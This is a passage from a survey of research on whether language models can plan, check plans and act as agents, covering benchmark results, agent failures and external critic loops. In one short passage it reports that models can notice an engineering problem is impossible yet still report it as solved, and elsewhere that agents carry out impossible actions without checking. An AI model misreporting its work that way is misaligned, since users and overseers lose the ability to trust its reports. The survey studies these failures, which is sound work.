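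The difficulty of checking also depends on what produces the plans. The negative proofs use plans that return to earlier states or repeat effects, which a shortest plan would not do. A checker might work well on an optimal planner's output but poorly on a roundabout plan from a language model. The proofs also cover only checking, so they do not show which plans a transformer can learn to write.

Relying on remembered rules is an even bigger weakness for an audit here than it was with Gemini. Each model learned the rules of one domain from examples and never read a domain file, so any change to the rules would require retraining.

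### What changes when the model writes out the states

Sarrof and colleagues' results do not cover models that write out intermediate states, as Gemini did with the action-by-action prompt. Each new state then depends only on the previous state and the next action, so the model no longer has to search the whole plan for the last relevant action. But it has to copy every fact that stays the same, and Huang and colleagues proved that copying arbitrary text also has no C-RASP[Pos] program. Gemini made this kind of copying error when its written check dropped the fact that block 2 was on block 5.

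In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied which written formats work at greater lengths. They proved that with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, guaranteed length generalisation is limited to problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. FlipFlop and parity are in this class, so the limit does not rule them out, but the format still has to suit a counting program.

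One proposed solution is to log only real changes, with the old and new values. For the sequence "add red, add red, remove red", the log contains "absent → present" and "present → absent", with no entry for the second addition. Red appeared once and disappeared once, so counting the entries correctly shows that it is absent. To decide whether an action needs an entry, the model counts the earlier entries for the same fact. In effect, the log turns a general STRIPS plan into a well-formed one.

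Kraus and colleagues also gave each storage location a unique marker, so that the model could find it without relying on its position in the text. They proved that, with an unlimited supply of markers and an idealised learner, transformers can learn to perform any computation at lengths beyond those in training. In experiments on parity, models trained on inputs up to length 30 handled length 60 when they logged changes, while those using an ordinary step-by-step format failed.

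The change format also helped existing language models. Kraus and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and two smaller models code that repeatedly assigned new values to variables, and asked for the final values without writing out any reasoning. All three did much better when comments in the code recorded each old and new value. The researchers supplied those comments, and none of their experiments tested whether a model could write such comments itself while checking a plan.

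## Frontier models on planning competition tasks

Sarrof and colleagues trained small models on one domain at a time. Large commercial models instead read the rules of each new domain in the prompt and reason at length before they answer. Corrêa and colleagues tested three families of these models on writing plans for new tasks from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the conventional planners.

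### 360 new tasks

The researchers generated 45 tasks per domain, with the same range of sizes as the competition tasks. Because the tasks were new, the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. The tasks were also far larger than those GPT-4 had struggled with. In PlanBench, a common source of tasks in earlier studies, Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks, and the shortest plan for each has at most 16 actions. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and LAMA's longest plan for them had 1,194 actions.

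Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the domain file, the task file, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL checked the answers, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length. The conventional planners were LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

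| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu | DecStar | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 21 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| Childsnack | 44 | 38 | 23 | 31 | 18 |
| Floortile | 25 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Rovers | 16 | 14 | 31 | 28 | 34 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 15 | 22 | 17 | 21 |
| Spanner | 45 | 45 | 30 | 38 | 15 |
| Transport | 30 | 27 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
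| Total (360) | 245 | 205 | 234 | 227 | 204 |

GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the tasks and GPT-3.5 solved none, so nearly all of this progress is recent. In 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* still described progress on PlanBench as "surprisingly slow". Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had themselves written in the abstract of *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, a 2025 conference paper, that language models "fail to plan reliably".

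The unqualified claim that "language models cannot plan" is no longer tenable. The sceptics' practical advice has held up better, since this study is in effect one round of their LLM-Modulo design. Models now propose much better plans than GPT-4 did, but VAL still checks them.

### Where the lead comes from

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. Gemini was ahead by 45 tasks across four domains and behind by 34 across the other four. Without the Childsnack domain, Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. A second run might also change the order. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier version, solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with random ones. Random names are very unlikely to have made the tasks easier, so the difference is probably due to chance.

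The models and planners have different strengths. In Spanner, an agent walks towards a gate, collecting spanners on the way to tighten the nuts there. It can't walk back, and each spanner works only once. LAMA solved only 15 of the 45 tasks, probably because its heuristic ignores what actions make false and so treats one spanner as enough for every nut. Picking up every spanner along the way is an obvious solution from the rules, and both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks.

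In Rovers, where up to 29 vehicles share the work of collecting samples and sending data, LAMA solved more than twice as many tasks as either model. The models also did poorly in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Choosing the better of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Maidu for each domain would have solved 279 tasks, far more than either solved alone.

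### Long plans and their cost

Several of the models' valid plans have more than 200 actions. GPT-5's longest, for an elevator in Miconic, has 1,729. If a model got each action right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a 200-action plan 13% of the time and a 1,729-action plan about once in 35 million attempts. The models must therefore get far more than 99% of actions right on such tasks.

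However, a long plan doesn't necessarily require much search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers, the simple method Bylander described in 1994. The next move is always easy to choose with this method, so the difficulty is keeping track of hundreds of blocks.

The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time, so the comparison doesn't show what the planners could do with equal resources.

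The choice of tasks and time limits can make classical planners look worse against language models. For *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), the researchers chose 96 tasks in two domains to strain classical planners. GPT-5.2 solved all of them, while Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved 20 within the limit of five minutes per task.

### Random names and familiar domains

Corrêa and colleagues repeated the test with random strings in place of all the names. GPT-4 had earlier solved no Blocksworld tasks in that form, and GPT-4.1 solved none of the 360 tasks in this test. The number of tasks solved fell from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, and only from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

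Random names don't disguise a domain completely. The researchers read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often identified the domain, for example by inferring Sokoban from a grid with pushable objects. It consistently identified four of the domains and never identified the other four. The published scores for each group add up to the following totals.

| Domains | Gemini, ordinary names | Gemini, random names | GPT-5, ordinary names | GPT-5, random names |
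|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised by Gemini: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | 104 | 97 | 73 | 43 |
| Not recognised: Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner | 141 | 134 | 132 | 109 |

In the domains it did not recognise, Gemini still solved 134 of 180 tasks, or 74%. Corrêa and colleagues argue that it therefore does more than recall known domains. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory that language models plan only by approximate retrieval, because the names were unfamiliar and, as far as the model's reasoning shows, so were the domains.

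Recognition may still explain why Gemini held up so well in the other four domains. GPT-5's score fell by 41% in those four domains, compared with 17% in the remaining domains. If Gemini's score had also fallen by 41% in those four, its total would have been about 195 instead of 231. This estimate is rough because GPT-5 may simply cope less well with random names, and the researchers describe only Gemini's reasoning.

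*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) gives more direct evidence that recovering the meaning of names can help. In one renamed domain, o4-mini succeeded on 60% of tasks, and on 98% when asked to translate the names back into ordinary ones. To test whether models are reading the rules or recalling them, a benchmark could change a precondition in each well-known domain and count how often models still follow the old version.

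### What makes a task hard

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, defined structural difficulty as the length of the shortest plan. A decades-old planning heuristic ranked tasks by this length accurately, with an average correlation of 0.93. But a language model can find one version of a task much harder than another with the same shortest plan. On the same 40 Blocksworld tasks, Qwen 2.5-72B wrote 27 valid plans with ordinary names and 16 with meaningless ones.

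The model never declined to answer, and the extra failures came from malformed or impossible actions. An unexplained result in the paper's appendix calls for some caution: in another test with 40 tasks per domain, the same model solved 30% of Blocksworld tasks and 35% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks, so unfamiliar names did no visible harm in that test. Debnath and colleagues tested only older open models and make no claim about frontier models.

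Tasks also become harder as they grow. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks in which it had to dig certain blocks out of tall towers and stack them. In most of their tasks, the length of the shortest plan is

2 × (number of blocks above the target blocks) + 2 × (number of target blocks − 1).

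In one example, seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Moving the ten covering blocks to the table takes 20 actions, and moving block 3 takes two more, for a total of 22. On the tasks it solved, Gemini used about 47 tokens of reasoning per action of the shortest plan, which comes to roughly 1,000 tokens for this example. This steady rate suggests that the model works through the towers block by block. Incorrect answers were most common where the reasoning was longest, so an unusually long trace may be a warning sign, though a short one doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

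In Bohnet and colleagues' series with a growing number of target blocks, about 58% of the plans were valid, but only 21% of the tasks were solved optimally. This does not fit neatly with their description of an abrupt change from optimal plans to complete failure as tasks grow. They also credit the models in the competition study with solving tasks of up to 477 blocks in up to 1,194 steps, but those numbers are the size of the largest Blocksworld task and the length of LAMA's longest plan.

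Gemini far outperformed LAMA on these tasks, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of them within 60 seconds. But a short program written for this kind of task could solve all of them by clearing the target blocks and stacking them in order. General planners struggle because they have to search for a solution that the model, or a person, can find from the problem's structure.

### One box in a corridor

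In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested models on Sokoban puzzles that require almost no search. Each map is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the target square at the other and one box in between, so the player only has to keep moving in one direction and stop at the right moment. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-oss 120B and GPT-5-mini (their description of the set-up lists GPT-5) on corridors of 5 to 100 squares. Without tools, all three did markedly worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves.

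The main problem was counting. The models received each map as rows of characters and had to work out its length from them. Many answers moved in the right direction but for the wrong number of steps, and some put the player on the target square, as if the box were not there. On longer corridors, the models often repeated the same action or piece of reasoning until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

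Monti and colleagues suggest that if a model has a small probability p of miscounting at each step, its success rate on a corridor of length l is about (1 − p)ˡ. This formula fits only part of their data. With a constant p, accuracy would fall fastest at the start, but measured accuracy was fairly high on short corridors and then dropped quickly, so the risk per step probably grows with length. GPT-5-mini's accuracy also had an unexplained peak at around 50 squares.

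The models received the tasks in different forms, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the plans of several hundred actions in the competition study. A PDDL file names every square and lists its neighbors, so a model can follow the corridor from name to name without counting characters. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies and solved ten of the competition-style Sokoban tasks, a set that includes some with many boxes. An external planner helped GPT-5-mini only modestly with the corridors, because the model still had to describe the map correctly.

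### Newer models

Tests of later models use other kinds of puzzle, so their scores can't be added to the competition table. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning and planning with topological puzzles, including some about enclosure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on the competition tasks, averaged only 4.2% on *MindTopo*'s planning puzzles, which shows that success in one format need not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 19.8% and GPT-6 Astra 49.8%. On the easiest level, GPT-6 Astra reached 82% and people nearly 100%.

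*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of the difficult Sudokus and mazes they were given in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the Sudokus and 26% of the mazes in smaller samples of 50 each.

### Writing a valid plan and knowing that it is valid

Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the competition tasks unsolved and GPT-5 left 155. Corrêa and colleagues do not separate answers with an impossible action from those that missed the goal, used the wrong format or contained no plan. They report that they discarded plans that VAL rejected and that some of Gemini's runs with random names reached the limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, but neither fact shows how many unsolved tasks ended in a confident, invalid plan. The prompt asked for only the plan, so the models had no obvious way to express doubt.

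The study estimates p from the earlier formula, the share of a model's answers that are valid plans. Gemini's p is 68% overall, ranging from 33% in Sokoban to 100% in Spanner. The study does not measure t or f for the models as checkers, because they were never asked to judge their plans. A model that could identify all its wrong answers would score the same 245 as one that judged every answer valid. A user who received only the plans, without VAL, could not tell these two models apart.

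*PlanningBench* (2026) sorts models' failures on planning tasks with many constraints, excluding refusals and blank answers. For both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than 60% of the failures were wrong calculations or assignments, such as scheduling errors. Another 15% of GPT-5.4's failures and 20% of Gemini's came from omitting a required constraint or detail. A plan that omits a constraint can still look orderly, so a reader who doesn't check it against the full list of constraints may miss the problem.

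Research suggests that smaller models' verdicts may not reflect everything they represent internally. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of question about planning tasks. When the models judged whether a candidate answer was valid, they were right 50% of the time on average, while a simple classifier that used their internal activations was right 66% of the time. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on valid plans may distinguish valid from invalid actions internally even when the probabilities they assign to those actions do not.

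Huang and colleagues also found that the eight kinds of question depend on two separate abilities. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to judge whether an action is possible and what state it leads to, which is needed to replay a plan. They did little to improve the ability to work out which states can be reached at all. This may partly explain Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' finding that agents rarely notice when a task has no solution.

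The October Sudoku tests are more informative about failures because the researchers separated missing answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 23 of the 50 puzzles, running out of tokens on 14. A missing answer wastes money but can't mislead anyone. GPT-6.1 Sol returned 12 completed grids that broke a basic rule of Sudoku, an error anyone can find by looking for a repeated digit in a row, column or box.

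## Agents that carry out plans under hidden rules

The models in the competition study only wrote plans, and VAL rejected the invalid ones before anyone could act on them. An agent, meaning a language model that acts on its surroundings through software tools, may carry out part of a bad plan before the mistake shows. It also usually gets its task in ordinary language, without a PDDL file. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested how well models plan and act under these conditions.

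### Fifty tasks and a hidden judge

The researchers wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, ten in each of five domains. GPT-5 translated the files into English, and the researchers checked the translations by hand. The models saw only these translations, which included every rule. Three of the domains are standard, including Blocksworld. The other two are new and cover assigning patients to hospital beds and traffic to servers.

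In the first server task, two servers each handle one "bucket" of traffic, and a third bucket is waiting. The goal is to have all three buckets on the first server and the second server switched off. A server can only be switched off when it has no traffic, so a valid plan frees the second server's bucket, assigns that bucket and the waiting one to the first server, and switches off the second server last.

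The study had two parts. In the first, a model read the description and either wrote a complete plan or answered that the task was unsolvable. In the second, an agent had nine tools. Seven only returned information, one carried out an action, and one ended the episode. Attempting an action with an unmet precondition, such as switching off the second server too early, also ended the episode at once. This was because such an action might be dangerous in a real hospital or data centre. A misspelt name only produced an error message. VAL applied the hidden rules in both parts.

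The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, all far behind the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers chose models without built-in long reasoning because the prompting strategies under test were designed for such models. They compared six strategies for writing full plans, from a direct request to Tree of Thoughts, and three agent designs. ReAct, the plain agent, alternates between a line of reasoning and one tool call. Reflexion adds a memory for lessons, and the third agent adds a critic. Running each combination once produced 1,200 written plans and 600 agent episodes.

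These are the shares of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved:

| Model | Full plan, direct request | Full plan, best strategy | ReAct | Reflexion | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

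The best result was 78% for full plans and 40% for agents. Some of this gap comes from comparing the best of six strategies with the best of three designs, but every model also did worse as an agent than when asked directly for a plan.

The gains from prompting are less certain. GPT-4o's score rose 20 points when it reasoned step by step first, but with 40 tasks and many comparisons, a difference had to reach 25 points to be statistically significant, and none did. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the score of three of the four models. Self-Refine never raised a score by more than five points, but its critique step was limited to problems such as wrong names and formatting, so this is weak evidence about self-verification.

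Most failed plans contained an impossible action. Plans that could be carried out but missed the goal were much rarer, at 2.5–9% depending on the strategy.

### Why acting need not be worse

One might expect agents to score lower because acting is harder than writing a plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues proved that in their environment it need not be. From any method for writing full plans, one can build an agent that works as follows:

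1. It makes four information calls, which return the task overview, the objects, the actions and the current state. Together these determine the task.
2. It runs the planning method internally, without touching the environment.
3. It carries out the resulting plan in order.
4. It submits its claim that the goal holds. If the method found the task unsolvable, it skips step 3 and submits that claim instead.

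The environment is deterministic, starts in the same state as VAL's replay and applies the same rules, so a valid written plan also works when the agent carries it out. An invalid plan scored zero under the planning method, so the agent can't do worse. Given enough calls, the agent is therefore at least as successful as the planning method on every task. A plan of L actions needs L + 5 calls, and the budget was the larger of 20 calls and three times the length of the shortest plan. The server task needs 9 of its 20 calls, and every successful written plan in the study would have fitted its budget.

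The proof shows that a good agent exists, but not that GPT-4o becomes one when it runs as a ReAct agent. The agent in the proof thinks through the whole task before its first move, whereas a ReAct agent chooses one call per turn. The agents also get a different task description from the one used for written plans. In the server example, the goal for written plans is to have all three buckets on the first server, while the agents' goal is to have the traffic on one server "if possible". These goals are equivalent here because the second server has to be off, but a model may find one easier to work with. The researchers therefore attribute the shortfall to how the agent design presents the task, what the agent looks at, and when it commits to an action. One could separate these causes by giving the agents the written-plan description and having them write a full plan before acting.

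### Agents that rarely look

The instructions warned that a single invalid move would end the episode and advised agents to query the state when unsure, but agents did so before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the episodes with at least one action, they never queried the state. The budget allowed a query before every step of a shortest plan, yet an average episode had 5.8 actions and 0.5 state queries. About two-thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

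Agents don't strictly need to check the state in these tasks, because only their own actions change it. In one published episode, GPT-4o queried the state once at the start of the server task and then made all four moves correctly. The same models did better when they wrote a full plan without being able to check the state. Infrequent checking therefore explains why agents gained so little from their tools, but not why they did worse than models that couldn't check.

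Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to each action before they had a complete plan. Such an agent can easily stack A on B too early, as in the bad plan for the three blocks.

The critic was a separate call to the same model that reviewed every proposed action. With the critic, 66% of episodes ended with an impossible action, compared with 67% without it. Since only approved actions reached the environment, the critic must have approved an impossible action in about two-thirds of the episodes. It also rejected so many proposals that 15.0% of episodes ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for ReAct. The critic had the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state itself, so it was unlikely to catch a mistake about the state that both had made.

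The original Reflexion agent could retry a failed task, but in this test of reflection an impossible action ended the episode. The model therefore wrote lessons only after malformed calls, such as one with a misspelt name, and could not learn from breaking a precondition. These lessons didn't help, but the test did not measure reflection across several attempts.

The researchers recommend that a sound validator block impossible actions before they take effect, though they did not test whether agents would then recover.

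### Tasks that have no solution

Sometimes the right answer is that no plan exists. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of network security, where an analyst may want to show that no sequence of steps would let an attacker in.

Ten of the 50 hidden-rule tasks were unsolvable. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made them by slightly changing solvable ones, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city or by asking for a tower of blocks that forms a circle. They told GPT-5 not to include hints in its descriptions and told the models how to report that a task had no solution.

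The models recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. The rate was similarly low for written answers (22 of 240) and agents (10 of 120). Thirteen of the 22 successes among written answers came from one easy task, in which a robot has no gripper that can pick anything up. Without that task, the rate for written answers falls from 9.2% to 4.2%. Agents that missed the problem usually carried on until they tried something impossible.

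Models wrongly claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks. Such claims were correct 32 times out of 33, but the absence of a claim was almost no evidence that a plan existed. The prompt for written plans may have contributed to the low detection rate, because it told models to "make the safest progress" if they were unsure.

Models trained to reason at length do better, but the evidence on planning tasks is older. In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reported results for OpenAI's o1-preview on 100 Blocksworld tasks, each made impossible by adding one more "x on y" condition to the goal. Adding "C on A" would make the three-block task impossible, for example. The model received the full PDDL files, which rule out a loose reading of "on" in which A is on B even when C lies between them.

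| o1-preview's response | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable task: said that it was unsolvable | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable task: returned an empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Unsolvable task: wrote a full plan | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable task: wrongly said that it was unsolvable | 0% | 11.5% |

The researchers counted empty plans as failures, since an empty plan is correct only if the goal already holds. Interpreting them more generously, as a sign of doubt, would raise the first figure to at most 46%.

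With random names, o1-preview called 16% of the 100 unsolvable tasks impossible, and 11.5% of the 600 solvable ones. With this many tasks, a difference this small could be due to chance. If half of all tasks were unsolvable, its claims of impossibility would be right only 58% of the time.

Later results suggest that the kind of obstacle matters. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5 was the most robust of the tested models on unsolvable tasks. In general, the models noticed an explicit contradiction in the instructions much more often than missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when the task needed a tool that the researchers had removed. But this benchmark has no formal model to check each action against.

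*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), which tested models including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, found that models can notice that an engineering problem is impossible and still report it as solved. Even when a model correctly answers "unsolvable", it gives no proof, whereas a planner can supply an unsolvability certificate for others to check.

### A simulator that allows mistakes

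Agents do comparatively better when a wrong move carries no penalty. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a simulator where it could list the possible actions, try one, see the resulting state and start again. They compared this agent with the same model writing full plans on 102 Blocksworld competition tasks, with 180 seconds per task. Whenever a full plan failed validation, the model received the original prompt again without feedback.

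| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Full plans, repeated attempts | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Agent with simulator | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | – |

The agent solved three more tasks, but it used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. The three extra solutions took about 14.4 million tokens in total. Each method ran only once, so the ranking could easily change in a second run.

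GPT-4o's large deficit as an agent did not appear here. The forgiving simulator is a plausible reason, although the model and the tasks also differed. The full-plan method also had an advantage, because it was a generate-then-verify loop with a sound checker. It made a median of two attempts on the tasks it solved and 15 on the tasks it failed.

The agent gave up on six tasks because it judged them unsolvable. The same model found valid plans for four of them by the other method, and the remaining two were almost certainly solvable too, as Blocksworld tasks normally are. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore made the opposite mistake to the models in the hidden-rule study, which almost never gave up on a solvable task. If the agent had solved those four tasks, its lead would have grown from three tasks to seven.

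Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback the agent received. The simulator confirms that an action was possible and reports when the goal has been reached, but the model has to judge for itself whether it is getting closer. A failed software test, by contrast, often points to what is wrong. They propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal after each step, which would test this explanation.

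### How far a plan runs before its first failure

When mistakes aren't fatal, an agent's final score can hide how many it made. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose recording the position of the first action that the environment rejects, called the first-error depth. For a run of T actions with its first error at position d, the share completed before the error is (d − 1)/T. The bad plan for the three blocks has d = 5 and T = 6, so it completes two-thirds of its actions before the error. A run without errors has d = T + 1 and scores 1. A program finds d by applying each tool's rules, so no language model has to judge the run.

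In one example, an agent has to delete a contact from a phone. It first gives the tool the phone number instead of the required internal identifier, and the tool rejects the input. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. The task succeeds, but the first-error depth is 1.

Such recoveries can account for nearly all of an agent's successes. In one set of 200 function-calling tasks, Llama-4 Maverick followed an unchecked plan. Only 10 runs had no rejected call, and all 10 succeeded. So did 138 of the other 190, for an overall success rate of 74%. If each run had ended at its first rejected call, the success rate would have been 5%.

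Rezaeian and colleagues also tested whether checking the plan beforehand helps. A language model reviewed it for missing information, unmet preconditions and similar faults, and the planner could submit up to five versions. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| Tasks | Method | Task succeeded | No rejected call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | No plan | 61% | 69% |
| Function calling | Unchecked plan | 94% | 47% |
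| Function calling | Checked plan | 94% | 94% |
| ToolSandbox | No plan | 59% | 74% |
| ToolSandbox | Unchecked plan | 69% | 48% |
| ToolSandbox | Checked plan | 63% | 94% |

ToolSandbox is a simulated environment in which tools change a shared state. On both sets, an unchecked plan raised the success rate but led to many more runs with rejected calls. Checking the plan removed most of those errors, though it may also have removed some of the gain in success on ToolSandbox. The system also used more computation when it checked plans, so the checking itself may not explain all of the improvement.

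On 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, the check made no clear difference. In a follow-up with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer, the share of runs without a rejected call changed by 0.6 percentage points (confidence interval −1.8 to 3.0), while each task took about 40,700 more tokens and three more minutes. The researchers suggest that the customer's replies make a plan out of date before the agent finishes it.

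### Comparing each result with what the agent expected

Another approach is to check the plan while it runs. In *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), a model writes up to five actions at a time, each with a short description of what it should achieve. A checker compares this description with what happens. If they match, the next action goes ahead. Otherwise, the system discards the remaining actions, and the model plans again from the current situation. Actions that only gather information need no description.

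In one case, an agent that wrote its actions in batches without checks tried to put a cup into a closed oven, then switched on the empty oven and waited. An agent with the check made a new plan after the same move failed, and opened the oven first.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Batches, no check | Batches with check | Tokens with check, relative to one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in text | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 65% |
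| Science experiments in text | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 69% |
| Household robot with images | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 71% |

The scores run from 0 to 100. Checking recovered almost all of the points lost to batching and still used 29–35% fewer tokens than planning one action at a time.

For text, the checker was a simple measure of similarity between the two descriptions, and it was nearly perfect on a hand-labelled sample. For images, a vision-language model decided whether a picture matched the prediction, and it was less accurate. Zhu and colleagues compared 300 of its verdicts with human labels. The model was right in 202 of 232 easy cases (87%), where the action had failed and nothing had changed, and in 44 of 68 hard cases (65%), where the action had changed something.

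The published precision and recall fit these counts exactly if all the easy cases were mismatches and all the hard ones were matches. In that case, the checker missed 30 of 232 mismatches and raised a false alarm on 24 of 68 matches. It let the batch continue 74 times, and the outcome was as expected in only 44 of those cases (59%). This is too unreliable for an audit, but the agents still scored well, probably because a false alarm only leads to another round of planning and a later check may catch a missed error.

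The comparison also comes after the action, so it can't prevent irreversible effects. In the server task, it would show that switching off the second server had failed, but only after the episode had ended.

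## External checkers that decide which plans pass

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), the Arizona State University group that measured GPT-4's self-critique, argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a language model should only propose plans, while separate programs called critics determine which ones to use. In their design, LLM-Modulo, the whole plan is checked before anyone acts on it.

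### The LLM-Modulo loop

1. The model receives the task and writes a candidate plan.
2. A converter, which may be the same model, puts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. The critics test the plan. Hard critics check whether it is correct, for example in its preconditions, timing and use of resources. Soft critics judge matters such as style or the user's preferences.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
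5. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until it runs out of rounds.

For PDDL tasks, VAL can serve as the hard critic. A language model may act as a soft critic, because the guarantee doesn't depend on soft critics. People help write the rules once per domain and complete the description of each task, but they don't take part in the loop of generating and checking plans. Someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer, much as the owner of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, unknowingly gave it cues.

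If every hard critic is sound, any plan that leaves the loop satisfies all the constraints they cover, however poor the model is.

The design does not guarantee a valid plan. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being valid and the critics accept every valid plan, ten rounds produce one 40% of the time. More rounds do not help if the model never writes a valid plan. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, Kambhampati's group solved 70% of Logistics problems but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, for which GPT-4 rarely proposed a usable plan.

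The design also does not guarantee that the critics cover everything that matters. If nobody has written a critic for the budget, the loop can return a plan that exceeds it.

Alternatively, the model can translate the task into PDDL and leave the planning to a conventional planner. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that this can be orders of magnitude more efficient when a planner can handle the task. They argue that critics are more flexible because a team can add them one at a time, including critics for constraints that no planner's input language can express. They compare this approach to NASA mission planning, in which each specialist can at best certify "no objection" to a proposed plan.

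### Planning a trip with critics

The group's early test outside classical planning used TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip requests, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400. The model receives lists of flights, restaurants and accommodation and has to write an itinerary for each day. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) turned the benchmark's scoring rules into critics. Some checked the format, some common sense (for example, that every restaurant exists in the data), and some the user's requirements, such as the budget and room type. The model had up to ten rounds to produce an itinerary that passed.

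With the critics, GPT-4-Turbo solved 37 of 180 requests (20.6%), up from 8 (4.4%), and GPT-3.5-Turbo solved nine, up from none. Since the critics were also the scoring rules, every plan they accepted counted as correct. The scores therefore measure how often the model found an acceptable plan within ten rounds and don't measure how good the critics were. GPT-4-Turbo found no acceptable plan for the other 143 requests, so the system had none it could safely return.

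A plan that is "sound relative to the critics" is guaranteed to meet only the constraints those critics check. When GPT-3.5-Turbo had to satisfy only the common-sense critics, about 30 of its 180 final travel plans met all the common-sense rules, but only five of those also met the user's requirements. The other 25 or so broke the budget or some other condition of the request.

The follow-up *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) used newer models and three more kinds of scheduling task, and again allowed ten rounds.

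| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip through 3–10 cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

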